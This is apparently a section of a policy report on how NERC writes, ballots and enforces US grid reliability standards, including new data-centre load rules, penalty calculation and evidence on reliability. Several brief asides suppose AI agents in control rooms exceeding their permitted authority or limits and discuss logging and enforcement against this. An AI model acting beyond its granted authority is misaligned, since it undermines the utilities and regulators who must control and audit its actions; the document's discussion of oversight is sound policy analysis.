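A new standard begins with a Standard Authorization Request, a document that describes a risk to the grid and what a standard should do about it. The Standards Committee, made up of industry representatives, decides whether to accept the request and appoints a team to draft the standard. Most of the team's members are engineers lent by companies that will have to comply with it.

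NERC posts the team's draft for comment, normally for 45 days, and holds a ballot near the end of that period. If the draft fails, the team revises it in response to the comments and NERC posts it again. A draft that passes goes to a final ballot, normally open for ten days, in which voters can change their votes after reading the team's replies to objections. NERC's board then decides whether to adopt the standard. If it does, NERC files the standard with FERC.

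Companies rarely have to comply as soon as FERC approves a standard. Each standard's implementation plan gives them time to buy equipment, change procedures and train staff, and the industry votes on that plan too. The small solar and wind plants that FERC brought under the standards in 2024 had almost two years to comply.

### Working through one ballot

Companies and other interested parties join a ballot pool for each proposed standard, and NERC sorts them into ten segments by type of business. To pass, a draft needs responses from at least 75% of the pool (NERC, *First Quarter Report 2008 on Voting Results*, 2008) and two-thirds of the weighted vote in favour.

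A segment with ten or more votes has a weight of 1, and a smaller segment gets 0.1 for each vote. NERC multiplies each segment's weight by the share of its voters who voted yes, adds up the results and divides by the total weight. The figures below come from NERC's *CIP-014-3 Ballot Result Summary*, which covers a proposed revision of the physical security standard.

| Segment | Yes | No | Weight | Weighted yes |
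|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Transmission owners | 43 | 31 | 1.0 | 0.581 |
| 2. Regional grid operators | 5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.500 |
| 3. Utilities that serve customers | 36 | 23 | 1.0 | 0.610 |
| 4. Utilities that depend on others' lines | 6 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.545 |
| 5. Generators | 29 | 26 | 1.0 | 0.527 |
| 6. Brokers and marketers | 22 | 20 | 1.0 | 0.524 |
| 7. Large electricity users | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Small electricity users | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
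| 9. Governments and regulators | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| 10. Regional entities | 4 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.400 |
| Total | 147 | 108 | 6.4 | 3.888 |

About 84% of the pool responded, enough for a quorum. The draft fell short of the required two-thirds, with 3.888 out of 6.4, or 60.75%. Two more members voted no without giving a reason, so NERC left their votes out of the calculation. A voter who wants to block a draft therefore has to tell the drafting team what is wrong with it.

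The weighting matters most when the large segments agree. Transmission owners and the utilities that serve customers cast 133 of the 255 votes, a majority. If all of them had voted no and everyone else had voted yes, the draft would have received 48% on a simple count. With weighting, it would have received 4.4 out of 6.4, or 69%, and passed. If the generators had also voted no, support would have dropped to 53% and the draft would have failed. One segment cannot block a standard that all the others want, and in this ballot blocking one would have taken three large segments.

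This protection is weaker than it looks, because NERC lets a company join every segment in which it does business. A large utility that owns transmission lines, serves customers, runs power plants and trades electricity can vote in segments 1, 3, 5 and 6. Those four had 62.5% of the total weight, so such utilities could have blocked the draft if they dominated all four.

Weighting also gives no influence to people who don't take part. Only one large electricity user joined this pool, and it did not vote, so the segment counted for zero. Data centre companies, which NERC now wants to regulate, would naturally belong to this segment.

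### The record on speed

In 2007 NERC told FERC that it could develop most standards within 12 months and the more complicated ones within 15. By 2010 the average was 21.7 months, according to NERC figures cited by First and Faugust. After three years NERC had answered only about 15% of the directives in Order 693, or roughly 50 of more than 330.

FERC was partly responsible for the backlog. In 2008, while NERC was still working through Order 693, FERC approved the first cybersecurity standards and ordered 106 changes to them. Companies complained that drafting teams took their experts away from their regular jobs, and NERC's board spent much of its time deciding which directives to handle first. FERC issued fewer directives after 2010, and NERC caught up.

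FERC had foreseen some of the delay. NERC's process follows the rules of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits the procedures of many private standards bodies. In Order 672, FERC accepted this kind of process as one reasonable way to meet the Act's requirements for openness and balance, but doubted that it would produce standards quickly enough.

Standards on difficult subjects still take years to write. In 2023 FERC ordered new standards for inverter-based plants and let NERC deliver them in three groups. NERC filed the second group in November 2025 (FERC, 2026), and FERC approved it the following February. In August 2026 NERC was still working on the last group, according to Texas RE (2026), the regional entity for most of Texas.

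Failed ballots are one reason a standard can take years to write. In November 2025, a proposed standard that would make companies supply more detailed computer models for studying inverters received only 32% support, according to the New York State Reliability Council's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2025). The project behind it had opened in 2022.

Voters may not support a draft even when FERC has set a deadline. In October 2023 the Standards Committee appointed a team to write a standard on planning for extreme heat and cold. Because FERC had set a deadline, the committee let the team shorten the first comment period from 45 days to 25, later ones to 15, and the final ballot from ten days to five. NERC's board papers show that the first draft was still open for comment for the full 45 days in the spring of 2024, and it received 18.69% of the weighted vote.

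### When voters reject what FERC has ordered

The dispute of March 2010 arose because Section 215 obliged NERC to comply with a FERC directive, but NERC's own procedures let industry voters reject a standard written to comply with it. FERC pointed to one project in which "balloting down" had delayed a required change indefinitely. FERC called this a misuse of the process that would defeat the purpose of the Act.

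NERC and the trade associations argued that the Act requires an open and balanced process, and that FERC was overriding that process. FERC replied that openness did not require the particular ANSI-accredited process NERC used. Anyone who disagreed with a directive could ask FERC to reconsider and then go to court, but once the directive was final, NERC had to comply.

NERC then wrote a new rule, which FERC approved. If the normal process does not produce a draft that responds to a directive, NERC's board can:

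- send the draft back to the Standards Committee with instructions;
- hold a technical conference followed by a vote that needs only 60%, not two-thirds;
- tell the Standards Committee or NERC's managers to prepare a draft that complies.

The physical security draft, which received 60.75%, would have passed under the lower threshold of 60%. The third power goes further and lets the board act without the voters' approval. The board has since used the rule, known as Section 321, to send FERC a cold-weather standard that had not passed a ballot, as RTO Insider's *NERC Board Approves Cold Weather Standard* reported.

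### Can FERC do anything about a weak response?

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a supervised self-regulatory body for developers of frontier models, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. Thomas compares FINRA's supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), with FERC. The SEC can add to or delete from the rules of the bodies it supervises. Thomas writes that FERC can order a standard on a specific matter but "cannot impose consequences for an inadequate response."

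Thomas is right that FERC cannot write the standard itself, but the claim about consequences is too strong. FERC can remand an inadequate standard and set a deadline for the next version. Section 215 also lets FERC take action against NERC to make it comply with a FERC order, and First and Faugust note that FERC has cited that provision as one basis for setting deadlines. NERC faced another consequence in 2010, when FERC made it change its own rules and the industry's voters lost their veto over responses to directives.

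Still, none of these consequences puts a rule in place. If NERC files a weak standard, FERC must either approve it and order improvements, or remand it and wait. Companies have no adequate rule to follow in the meantime. Thomas would close this gap by letting the supervisor of an AI body impose its own rule if the body failed to respond adequately. Thomas accepts that a politicised supervisor might use this power to take over the drafting, and would limit the subjects its edits could cover, require it to give reasons and allow appeals to the courts. A body that approved AI autonomy in control rooms would face the same choice, but its supervisor would be less likely to have the engineering knowledge to write a rule itself.

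### Data centres that disconnect together

NERC's most urgent current project concerns the electricity demand of data centres. Their computers cannot tolerate even a brief drop in voltage, so most sites have backup batteries and generators. When a short circuit elsewhere on the grid disturbs the voltage, a site may switch to its own supply within a fraction of a second. This protects the computers but suddenly removes the site's demand from the grid, leaving power plants producing more than customers use.

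In July 2024 a fault on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia caused data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts to disconnect from the grid almost simultaneously. NERC published a review of such losses in January 2025 and another, on cryptocurrency mines, in January 2026. The danger is similar to that posed by the inverters that disconnected together in California.

AI training creates a second problem because thousands of processors calculate in step and then pause to exchange results, so a site's demand can rise and fall repeatedly within seconds. Power plants have to follow these swings. If the swings match a natural frequency of the grid or a generator, they can grow.

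NERC could not order data centres to change their settings because it had not registered their owners, so it began with the companies it had registered. In September 2025 it issued a Level 2 alert, which recommends actions to registered entities and requires them to report what they have done. In May 2026 it moved to Level 3, its highest level, which is for actions it considers essential but still does not make them compulsory. NERC's *Level 3 Alert* (2026), a paper on the draft, covered how utilities should model, study, monitor and connect data centres, and presented the alert as a stopgap while NERC wrote binding rules.

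NERC's plan also included a reliability guideline, which is voluntary advice, according to a schedule from EPRI (2026), the electricity industry's research institute. Alerts and guidelines had not been enough for inverters, and this time NERC moved beyond them sooner. In March 2026, six months after the first alert, it told FERC that it would speed up its plans and file binding standards by the end of the year.

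### Deciding which data centres to register

On 1 April 2026 NERC proposed a new kind of registered entity, the "Computational Load Entity". According to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026), it would have covered sites of at least 20 megawatts, connected at 60 kV, with more than one megawatt of computing equipment. The 20-megawatt and 60 kV figures resemble the thresholds NERC had adopted for inverter-based plants.

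After the first round of comments, NERC split the category into Computational Load Owners, which own and maintain a site, and Computational Load Operators, which run it. It opened the new version to comment from 19 August to 18 September (NERC, 2026). NERC told Texas grid users that registration would now apply only to sites of 50 megawatts or more connected at 100 kV or higher (NERC, 2026).

The change spares smaller companies the cost of complying, but it brings back a problem FERC had just dealt with for solar and wind plants, which is that many small sites can have a large effect together. Twenty sites of 45 megawatts could together drop 900 megawatts after one fault, and none would have to register. NERC may be right to start with the largest sites, which are few enough to register quickly, but it will need a way to learn how the smaller ones behave.

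The new categories cover AI companies as users of electricity. The definition includes training AI models and delivering AI services, alongside cryptocurrency mining and other computing. Two sites with the same electrical behaviour would have the same duties, even if one trained a frontier model and the other mined bitcoin. If an AI company rented space in somebody else's data centre, the site's owner and operator would have the duties. The standards would bring some AI developers into NERC's registry for the first time, but they would not give NERC a say in whether a developer may release a model or in what an AI system in a control room may do alone.

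### A standard in eight months

The Standards Committee accepted the request for Project 2026-02, which covers the new standards, and appointed a drafting team on 18 March 2026. Texas RE's *Large Load Accelerated Action Plan* (2026) described the timetable as moving "at the speed of risk". NERC limited the first phase to the most essential requirements and put off the rest until 2027. It also recruited an advisory group of experts who would each give the team at least three hours a week, according to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026).

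On 16 July, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) turned NERC's timetable into an obligation. The commissioners agreed with NERC's plan but wanted more certainty than a voluntary deadline could give. They ordered NERC to file the first standards by 31 December 2026, said they expected the registration changes by the same date, and required a plan for the second phase by 1 March 2027. The order left the content of the standards to NERC.

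Six days later, on 22 July, a routine disturbance caused data centres drawing nearly 3,900 megawatts to switch to their own generators. They were in the territory of PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026) called it the largest such event in PJM's history. The lost demand equalled almost two-fifths of the about 10,000 megawatts of large computational load that PJM serves. Control room staff kept the system stable, but the event affected frequency and power flows across the Eastern Interconnection.

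The standards had passed their final ballot by mid-October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). At the start of December 2026, the proposal still needed FERC's approval, after which companies would have an implementation period.

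NERC went from an accepted request to a filing in about eight months, compared with an average of 21.7 months in 2010. This is good evidence that the process can move quickly when NERC, FERC and most voters agree that a problem is urgent. But the filing came about 28 months after the Virginia event, and most of that time passed before NERC started a standards project. The filing also covered only a few essential requirements, so it is weaker evidence of how long a complete set would take.

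PJM asked FERC on 16 November to approve changes to its tariff, the contract terms under which it provides service. The changes would require sites of 50 megawatts or more to "ride through" disturbances, meaning that they stay connected during brief changes in voltage or frequency. PJM asked for the rule to take effect on 16 January 2027 and would give existing sites a year to comply. If FERC agrees, PJM's rule may bind data centres before NERC's does, though only in PJM's territory. A utility or grid operator could similarly limit an AI agent's authority through its contracts with the companies that supply or use the agent, without waiting for a national standard.

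### Reforming the process

NERC had begun modernising how it writes standards before the data centre project started. A task force consulted the industry during 2025 and published draft recommendations that October. More than 5,000 people attended its forums and presentations between May and December, according to Grid Monitor's *Member Representatives Committee Meeting Summary* (2025). NERC's board accepted the final recommendations at its first meeting of 2026, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Board Accepts MSPPTF Recommendations* (2026).

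The reform itself then had to go through comment and a ballot. NERC proposed changes to its Rules of Procedure and to the manual that governs drafting and voting. Texas RE (2026) listed a 60-day comment period from 26 August to 26 October, with voting in the last ten days. The reform took about 17 months from the start of the consultation to the end of the vote.

Shortening the comment periods is the simplest way to save time, but it would not save much. Under the normal rules, two rounds of comment and a final ballot take 100 days, about 15% of the 21.7 months that NERC needed on average for a standard in 2010. The shorter periods allowed for the extreme-temperature standard would cut the 100 days to 45, saving less than two months.

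Most of the delay must therefore come from the other steps, such as finding a team, agreeing on a draft and rewriting it after a failed vote. A reform would save more time if it settled the main disagreements before the first ballot, or limited each project to what is urgent, as NERC did with data centres. But the companies most likely to object are often the ones that will have to comply, and a draft written to win their early agreement may be the lowest common denominator standard that FERC warned against in 2006.

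## How are the standards audited and enforced?

Once a standard takes effect, the six regional entities check whether companies follow it, relying heavily on the companies to report their own violations. NERC's *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program and Organization Registration and Certification Program Mid-Year* (2025) counted 863 possible violations reported in the first half of 2025, about one for every two registered entities. The companies themselves found nearly 80% of them.

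### How violations come to light

The most thorough check is the scheduled audit. Regional entities audit reliability coordinators, balancing authorities and transmission operators at least every three years, and other companies at intervals that depend on the risk they pose. They announce an audit 270 days ahead and send a formal notification 90 days ahead. Because companies get this much notice, an audit mainly checks records they should have been keeping all along.

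A spot check is narrower than an audit and may cover a single standard. In a self-certification, a company states whether it complied with particular standards over a set period. Regional entities also open investigations after complaints or disturbances, and some standards require companies to submit data regularly. FERC's staff also run their own audits. In non-public cybersecurity audits in fiscal year 2025, they found that most of the companies' procedures met the standards but some possible violations and security risks remained, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025*.

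Companies are also expected to report their own violations outside these checks. ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026), from the regional entity for the Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic, tells them to report any new violation immediately. NERC treats a high volume of self-reports as a sign that companies are good at detecting their mistakes. But the number also rises for other reasons, such as new versions of standards and compliance problems that affect several related companies, according to the *Oversight Trends Update* (2026) from WECC, the western regional entity. The 80% figure covers only detected violations, and the number of undetected ones is unknown.

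Cybersecurity violations make up much of the total. Companies violated five cybersecurity standards more than 800 times in 2025, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026). The most-violated operations and planning standard, which covers maintenance of protective relays, had 89 violations. NERC says the cybersecurity standards are violated more often because they govern tasks companies perform very frequently, such as installing software updates and removing access for staff who leave.

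An AI agent that shifted generation all day might commit many small violations of a standard limiting its authority. The utility could report only the violations its records revealed, so it would need a log of each action the agent took and what it had permission to do at the time.

### One violation from discovery to closure

Suppose a utility that owns one of the three lines in the earlier example discovers that a repair crew fitted a smaller component 40 days ago, which cut the line's safe capacity from 400 megawatts to 350. Under the N-1 rule, operators should have capped the transfer at 700 megawatts, but they have been allowing 800. Errors of this kind are common. According to NERC, the standard on equipment ratings has been among the three most-reported operations and planning standards for five years.

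The utility corrects the rating, tells its operators and reports the violation. Its report must assess the risk, which ReliabilityFirst's *RF Risk Assessment Guidelines* (2024) describes as the likelihood of harm multiplied by its potential size. Here the harm could have been large, but only if another line had failed while the transfer was above 700 megawatts. The regional entity reviews this assessment because it affects how the case is closed and the size of any fine.

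The utility must also mitigate the violation, which means correcting it and preventing a repeat. It might replace the component, check other recent repairs and require crews to report every substitution. In a formal penalty case, the company certifies that the mitigation is complete and the regional entity verifies it, as a notice released with FERC's *Thirty First Determination Letter* (2021) shows. Over the past five years, companies completed about 80% of mitigation within six months of reporting the violation.

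The regional entity then chooses one of four ways to close the case.

| Route | Typical use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance exception | Minimal risk | The violation is recorded and corrected, with no penalty |
| Find, Fix, Track and Report | Minimal risk and some moderate risk | NERC posts a short description, with no penalty |
| Spreadsheet notice of penalty | More significant violations that need only a short record | NERC files a summary with FERC, sometimes with a fine |
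| Full notice of penalty | The most serious cases | NERC files a detailed record with FERC, usually with a fine |

Fewer than 10% of the violations processed in the first half of 2025 posed a moderate or serious risk, so most cases probably ended without a fine.

When a regional entity does seek a penalty, the company nearly always settles. First and Faugust report that only 44 of the 1,025 violations that NERC published in spreadsheet notices from 2011 to 2020 had no settlement agreement. A company that disputes the finding can ask for a hearing and appeal within NERC.

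NERC must file every penalty with FERC, and the penalty takes effect after 30 days unless the company asks for a review or FERC starts one. In 2008 FERC decided to examine settlements as closely as contested penalties, but it rarely intervenes. By First and Faugust's count, FERC has reviewed the facts of a case afresh only once, when it upheld a $52,000 penalty in 2015.

A company that loses at FERC can take the case to a federal appeals court. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit ruled that FERC could not fine federal agencies under section 215, although the standards still bind them. A private utility can therefore be fined for a violation, while a federal power agency that commits the same one cannot.

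### How a penalty is calculated

Section 215 requires a penalty to "bear a reasonable relation to the seriousness of the violation" and to consider the company's efforts to correct it promptly. NERC's sanction guidelines turn this into a calculation that starts with two ratings.

Each requirement has a violation risk factor, set in advance as lower, medium or high. NERC's *Violation Risk Factors* defines a high-risk requirement as one whose violation could directly cause or contribute to instability, separation of the grid or a cascading outage. The violation severity level measures how badly the company missed the requirement, on a scale of lower, moderate, high and severe. A company that misrated one line in a hundred would get a lower severity level than one that misrated twenty. The risk assessment in the self-report is separate from both ratings and concerns what could have happened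 in the particular case.

Together, the two ratings determine a range of daily penalties. The table NERC adopted for the first binding standards set this range at $1,000 to $3,000 when both ratings were "lower" and $20,000 to $1 million for a severe violation of a high-risk requirement. Enforcement staff choose a base amount within the range and then adjust it. A history of similar violations or an attempt at concealment raises the penalty, while self-reporting and cooperation reduce it. The guidelines recommend ranges for these adjustments, but staff may depart from them, according to ReliabilityFirst's *Considerations in Applying Credit in Penalty Assessments for an Entity's Cooperation* (2022).

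In the line example, suppose the requirement has a medium risk factor and the breach has a lower severity level. The original table gave a range of $2,000 to $30,000 a day for that combination. The base amount and percentages below are invented.

| Step | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Base of $5,000 a day for 40 days | | $200,000 |
| Similar violation two years earlier | Add 25% of the base | $250,000 |
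| Self-report, cooperation and prompt correction | Subtract 40% of the base | $170,000 |

If the utility had hidden the error, it would have lost the $80,000 credit. If staff had also added 100% of the base for concealment, the penalty would have been $450,000.

FERC set the legal maximum at $1 million per violation per day in 2006 and raises it for inflation. The January 2025 adjustment brought it to $1,584,648, or about $63 million over 40 days, which is more than 370 times the penalty in the example. Enforcement staff therefore have a lot of discretion in applying the formula, and the regional entity could also decide that the risk was minimal and impose no fine.

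### Penalties in practice

The largest penalty for violating reliability standards followed a blackout in Florida in February 2008. Florida Power & Light agreed in October 2009 to a $25 million settlement with FERC and NERC. It paid $10 million to the US Treasury and $10 million to NERC, and committed the other $5 million to improving reliability on its own system.

The largest known cybersecurity penalty is $10 million, which NERC filed in January 2019 for 127 violations, an average of about $79,000 each. NERC withheld the company's name, but news organisations identified it as Duke Energy. Many of the violations were minor individually, but NERC concluded that together they posed a serious risk. A year earlier, Pacific Gas and Electric had agreed to pay $2.7 million after a contractor left sensitive data about the utility's systems exposed on the internet.

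Most fines are much smaller. In October 2009 NERC filed 564 older, mostly minor violations by 140 companies in one batch. No fine was imposed for 541 of them, and eight companies paid a total of $91,000 for the other 23. NERC's mid-year report for 2025 breaks violations down by risk, cause and time to correct them, but doesn't give a total for fines.

Fines of this size would not make skimping on maintenance unprofitable. A company that saved $10 million a year (the figure used earlier) on tree trimming and a spare control room could pay a $170,000 penalty many times over. Companies are probably deterred more by the threat of a penalty closer to the legal maximum, the cost of mitigation, and extra attention from auditors. It is hard to say how much each contributes, because companies also have their own reasons to avoid blackouts.

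### Why NERC stopped treating every violation alike

In the first years of mandatory standards, regional entities audited every company of a given type against the same list of standards, whatever its size or importance to the grid. They also documented every violation with the same rigour. Even a minimal-risk violation with no fine could require a settlement agreement, a second document restating its terms, the original report or audit finding, a mitigation plan and proof that the company had completed the plan.

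In 2006 FERC rejected a proposal that companies report only violations with a material effect on reliability, because it thought that calling some violations less significant would send the wrong signal. But companies reported more than 1,200 violations in 2008 alone, and the regional entities could not keep up. Staff who were writing up old paperwork errors had less time for current dangers, and companies waited for decisions on violations they had already corrected.

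FERC accepted the batch of 564 in November 2009 and said that the record for each violation should be proportional to its importance. It later compared minor cases to parking tickets. NERC tried several shorter formats before settling on Find, Fix, Track and Report in 2011. FERC approved it the following March on four conditions:

- NERC had to set clear criteria for using it;
- the violations had to be posted publicly;
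- somebody had to verify the mitigation;
- the regional entities had to apply it consistently.

The larger change came in 2015, when FERC conditionally approved a programme that applied the same thinking to audits. Regional entities now decide what to audit by assessing how much each company could affect the grid and how well it manages its own compliance. They also consider a yearly list of priority risks. Texas RE's *2026 CMEP IP Update* reports that the 2026 list has a new entry on how control rooms give and use operating instructions.

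The 2015 programme also introduced compliance exceptions and self-logging. A company with self-logging privileges logs its minimal-risk violations instead of reporting each one separately, and the regional entity normally closes them as compliance exceptions. FERC insisted that the regional entity formally review a company's internal controls, the procedures for preventing and catching its own mistakes, before granting it these privileges.

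Concentrating on larger risks did not clear the backlog quickly. The average age of an open violation fell only from 11.86 months in 2012 to 11.2 in 2013. But the backlog fell by nearly 50% during 2025, according to RTO Insider. MRO, the regional entity for much of the central United States and two Canadian provinces, says a pilot scheme has significantly shortened the time needed for low-risk cases.

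### What risk-based enforcement may cost

FERC has approved most of NERC's requests for simpler enforcement but has resisted those that would give it less information about violations. In November 2014, NERC proposed to keep compliance exceptions off its website, arguing that publishing trivial cases wasted resources. FERC refused in February 2015. In 2017, it rejected proposals to stop publishing self-logged violations and to close some moderate-risk cases as compliance exceptions.

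NERC asked for reduced oversight again in 2021. It proposed that it and FERC review samples of compliance exceptions instead of receiving all of them each month, and that the fixed minimum interval for auditing the most important operators be ended. FERC rejected both changes in 2022, saying that some of NERC's proposals would "remove from [FERC's] review much of the ERO's enforcement". First and Faugust see these decisions as a careful balance, though their position as FERC lawyers may influence that view. They note that by 2025 NERC had not proposed reduced oversight again. Even so, three attempts in seven years suggest that the supervisor of a self-regulatory body must be prepared to refuse such requests, even when there are sensible administrative reasons for them.

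The supervisor also has to check that the industry body is supervising its delegates. In 2021 FERC found that NERC had failed to complete required audits of the regional entities, and worried that NERC's proposed replacement for those audits would weaken the structure FERC had set up in 2006.

Campaigners for disclosure complain that the public cannot see who breaks the cybersecurity rules. NERC long withheld the names of violators, and since 2020 it has not published cybersecurity penalty notices at all. The Secure the Grid website hosts notices that FERC released under the Freedom of Information Act, in its thirty-first letter responding to one request. NERC and FERC have a real reason for secrecy, since a notice that names a utility and describes its weaknesses could help an attacker. That reason is weaker once the utility has fixed the problem. Permanent secrecy also spares companies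 the embarrassment that might deter them when fines are small.

Compliance exceptions raise a similar worry, because a company that expects to pay nothing for a minor violation may put less effort into preventing the next one. FERC tried to limit this by requiring regional entities to consider whether a company that repeats a violation should still qualify for an exception. NERC reports that fewer than 16% of the moderate and serious violations filed over the past five years involved a company whose history counted against it. The figure is mildly reassuring, but it leaves out minimal-risk violations, where the incentive to be careful is weakest.

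No one has shown that risk-based enforcement makes the grid more reliable. FERC said in 2014 that the Find, Fix, Track and Report program had saved work, but that its direct benefit to reliability was "difficult to gauge". FERC was still asking for better metrics in a December 2024 order, and NERC's *Compliance Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2025) proposed a set in response.

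A regulator of AI autonomy would probably need risk-based enforcement too, because an agent could commit many small violations. Rating their risk would be difficult. If one agent exceeded its limit by two megawatts for a minute, the regional entity would reasonably call the risk minimal. But if this happened at all thirty utilities in the earlier example, whose agents run on the same model, the cause might be a shared fault. Six regional entities closing the cases separately could miss that fault, so they would need to record which model and version each agent used and compare cases across regions.

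The grid's usual sequence of report, correction and modest penalty relies on fixing problems after they are found, as when a utility replaces an undersized component before another line fails. That sequence would be less suitable for the release of frontier models, because a developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) cannot recall every copy. A regulator of releases would therefore have to check more before release.

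## Did mandatory standards make the grid more reliable?

Mandatory standards probably reduced some kinds of failure, though nobody has shown that they made the grid as a whole more reliable. They seem to have worked best against trees growing into power lines, a hazard they have covered since 2007. They did much less to keep power plants from freezing in winter, because no binding rule on winter preparation took effect until 2023.

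### Why the question is hard to answer

The best evidence would come from comparing two similar grids, one with binding standards and one without, but North America has no such pair. The first standards became binding across the United States on the same day, and Canadian provinces that share the network adopted them too.

The grid's mix of power sources also changed while the standards were in force. Coal plants supplied 28.5% of generating capacity at peak times in 2014 and 16.9% in 2024, according to NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025), while solar rose from 0.5% to 6.7%. Any change in reliability over those years could be due to this shift rather than the standards.

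Large blackouts are too rare to show whether the standards made the grid more reliable. Suppose one on the scale of 2003 happens every 20 years on average. Even if the standards had no effect, there would be a 39% chance of seeing none in the 19 years after June 2007. If the standards had halved the risk, the chance would be 62%. North America has had no blackout of that size since 2003, but this is only weak evidence that the standards helped.

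Smaller failures are common enough to count, but NERC began collecting its standard data on transmission outages only in 2008, when the rules were already binding. The data can show whether the grid has improved under mandatory standards, but not whether the standards caused the improvement. Older records of power cuts mostly reflect failures on local distribution lines, which NERC's standards do not cover. Macey and colleagues cite a tenfold rise in major US outages between the mid-1980s and 2012, but they also note that most outages start on those lines.

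A regulator of AI autonomy could avoid part of this problem by having utilities log their AI agents' errors for a year or two before any rule took effect, then introducing the rule in some regions before others. Model releases would be harder to study this way, because there are fewer of them and a released model is usually available in every region at once.

### What NERC's figures show

NERC's annual State of Reliability report includes a severity index that scores each day by combining losses of generation, transmission and customer demand. NERC also counts misoperations, in which protective equipment fails to disconnect a faulty line or disconnects a healthy one, and the hours in which operators deliberately cut off customers to save the system. The 2025 edition gives these figures, and the misoperation rates below are calculated from them.

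| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity index, total for the year | 478 | 537 | 519 | 472 | 493 |
| Misoperations | 1,170 | 1,172 | 1,154 | 1,118 | 1,085 |
| Misoperations as a share of all protection operations | 6.4% | 6.7% | 6.5% | 6.3% | 5.6% |
| Hours of deliberate cuts | 22.4 | 70.5 | 56.5 | 0 | 0.4 |

The severity index has no clear trend. NERC generally regards days scoring below 5 as having little impact. Only five days in these five years scored above 5, all in 2021 and 2022. The worst by far was 15 February 2021, at 26.09. All ten of the worst days had severe weather. The hours of deliberate cuts also depend heavily on a few storms and heatwaves, so two good years are little evidence of the standards' effect.

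The fall in misoperations is better evidence, because more than a thousand occur each year and NERC found the decline statistically significant. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* reports that the Midwest's rate fell to nearly 6% in 2024, the lowest in six years. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* puts the West's rate at 4.3% in the last quarter of 2025. But in the Northeast misoperations rose from 132 in 2020 to 191 in 2024, partly because of flooding and repeated failures of the same equipment.

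Fewer grid disturbances involved misoperations of protective equipment in 2024. Binding standards may have contributed, since they require companies to maintain this equipment and investigate its misoperations. But NERC explains the decline by pointing to task forces, workshops and analysis, all of which an industry body could have organised under voluntary rules.

Control-room software of the kind that failed in 2003 still breaks down. NERC recorded 42 significant failures in 2024, including 27 complete losses of the ability to monitor or control the grid. None of the 42 cut off power to any customers, and the yearly number has tended to fall since 2020.

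The 2026 edition, which covers 2025, is more mixed. NERC concluded that the grid continued to perform reliably, but reported more breakdowns at conventional power plants. According to a summary by the American Public Power Association (2026), which represents publicly owned utilities, the forced-outage rate was 9.2%, compared with a historical norm of 7% to 8%. Coal and combined-cycle gas plants accounted for most of the increase. Utility Dive (2026) notes that most large coal units are more than 40 years old. NERC's standards don't cover keeping old plants running.

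NERC's president, Robb (2026), told Congress in March that many operating measures showed strong trends, but that reliability events and near misses were still common. This may be because operators are improving while the grid is becoming harder to run.

### Trees and power lines

The case for the standards is strongest where they deal with trees. Trees started two cascading outages in the West in 1996 and helped cause the 2003 blackout, when NERC had no specific rule on them. In 2012, FERC's *Revisions to Reliability Standard for Transmission Vegetation Management* proposed approving a revised standard and called vegetation a recurring cause of blackouts.

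The first binding standard on vegetation, FAC-003-1, took effect on 18 June 2007, according to ReliabilityFirst's *Enforcement Explained*. It mainly covered lines of 200 kV and above. It required companies to have a programme for managing vegetation, but gave them considerable freedom to choose clearances.

The next version set a minimum distance between the line and the nearest plant. Electricity can jump through air, so a branch can cause a short circuit without touching the wire. The distance needed to prevent this depends on the line's voltage and its altitude, since thinner air insulates less well. NERC first calculated the distances from a formula. FERC wanted evidence that the formula was right, and engineers then tested how far electricity would jump from a conductor to a tree. T&D World's *Flashover Tests Verify Minimum Clearances* (2016) describes the tests as the basis for the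 distances in a later version, FAC-003-4.

Companies and auditors can both check compliance with such a rule using a measuring instrument. ReliabilityFirst's *Vegetation Management* says its staff walk along power lines to inspect the vegetation and also track past outages. FirstEnergy could not have read this standard as allowing the overgrown trees of 2003.

No cascading outage in North America since June 2007 is known to have started with a tree contacting a power line. At least three did between 1968 and 2003. If they had continued at that rate, the chance of going 19 years without one would have been at most about 20%. This suggests that mandatory standards helped, but it is far from proof.

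T&D World also concluded from the record since 2005 that the industry had reduced outages from trees growing into lines. NERC's more recent figures combine these with outages from trees falling onto lines. From 2020 to 2024, vegetation started roughly 400 transmission outage events a year. These events were less severe on average than those from any other cause NERC tracks, and the worst of them scored lower than the worst event from any other cause.

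Trees still cause outages during storms. On the transmission network's worst days in 2024, vegetation was the second-largest cause of lost capacity, after weather itself. Many of those trees probably blew onto the lines from outside the strip of land that the utility clears, and the standard does little to prevent that. The standard also doesn't cover most lines below 200 kV, where ReliabilityFirst calls vegetation outages a known risk.

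### Three large outages since 2007

On 26 February 2008, a Florida Power & Light engineer investigating a faulty switch at a substation near Miami disabled two layers of protective equipment, so when a short circuit occurred, nothing at the substation cleared it quickly. The disturbance disconnected 22 transmission lines and about 4,300 megawatts of generation, and customers lost about 3,650 megawatts.

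Investigators from FERC and NERC alleged that the company had broken several standards, and it settled without admitting that it had. By their account, the problem was mainly that the company didn't follow existing rules. Mandatory standards had been in force for only eight months, so the case is better evidence of how hard it is to change daily practice than of the standards' long-term effect.

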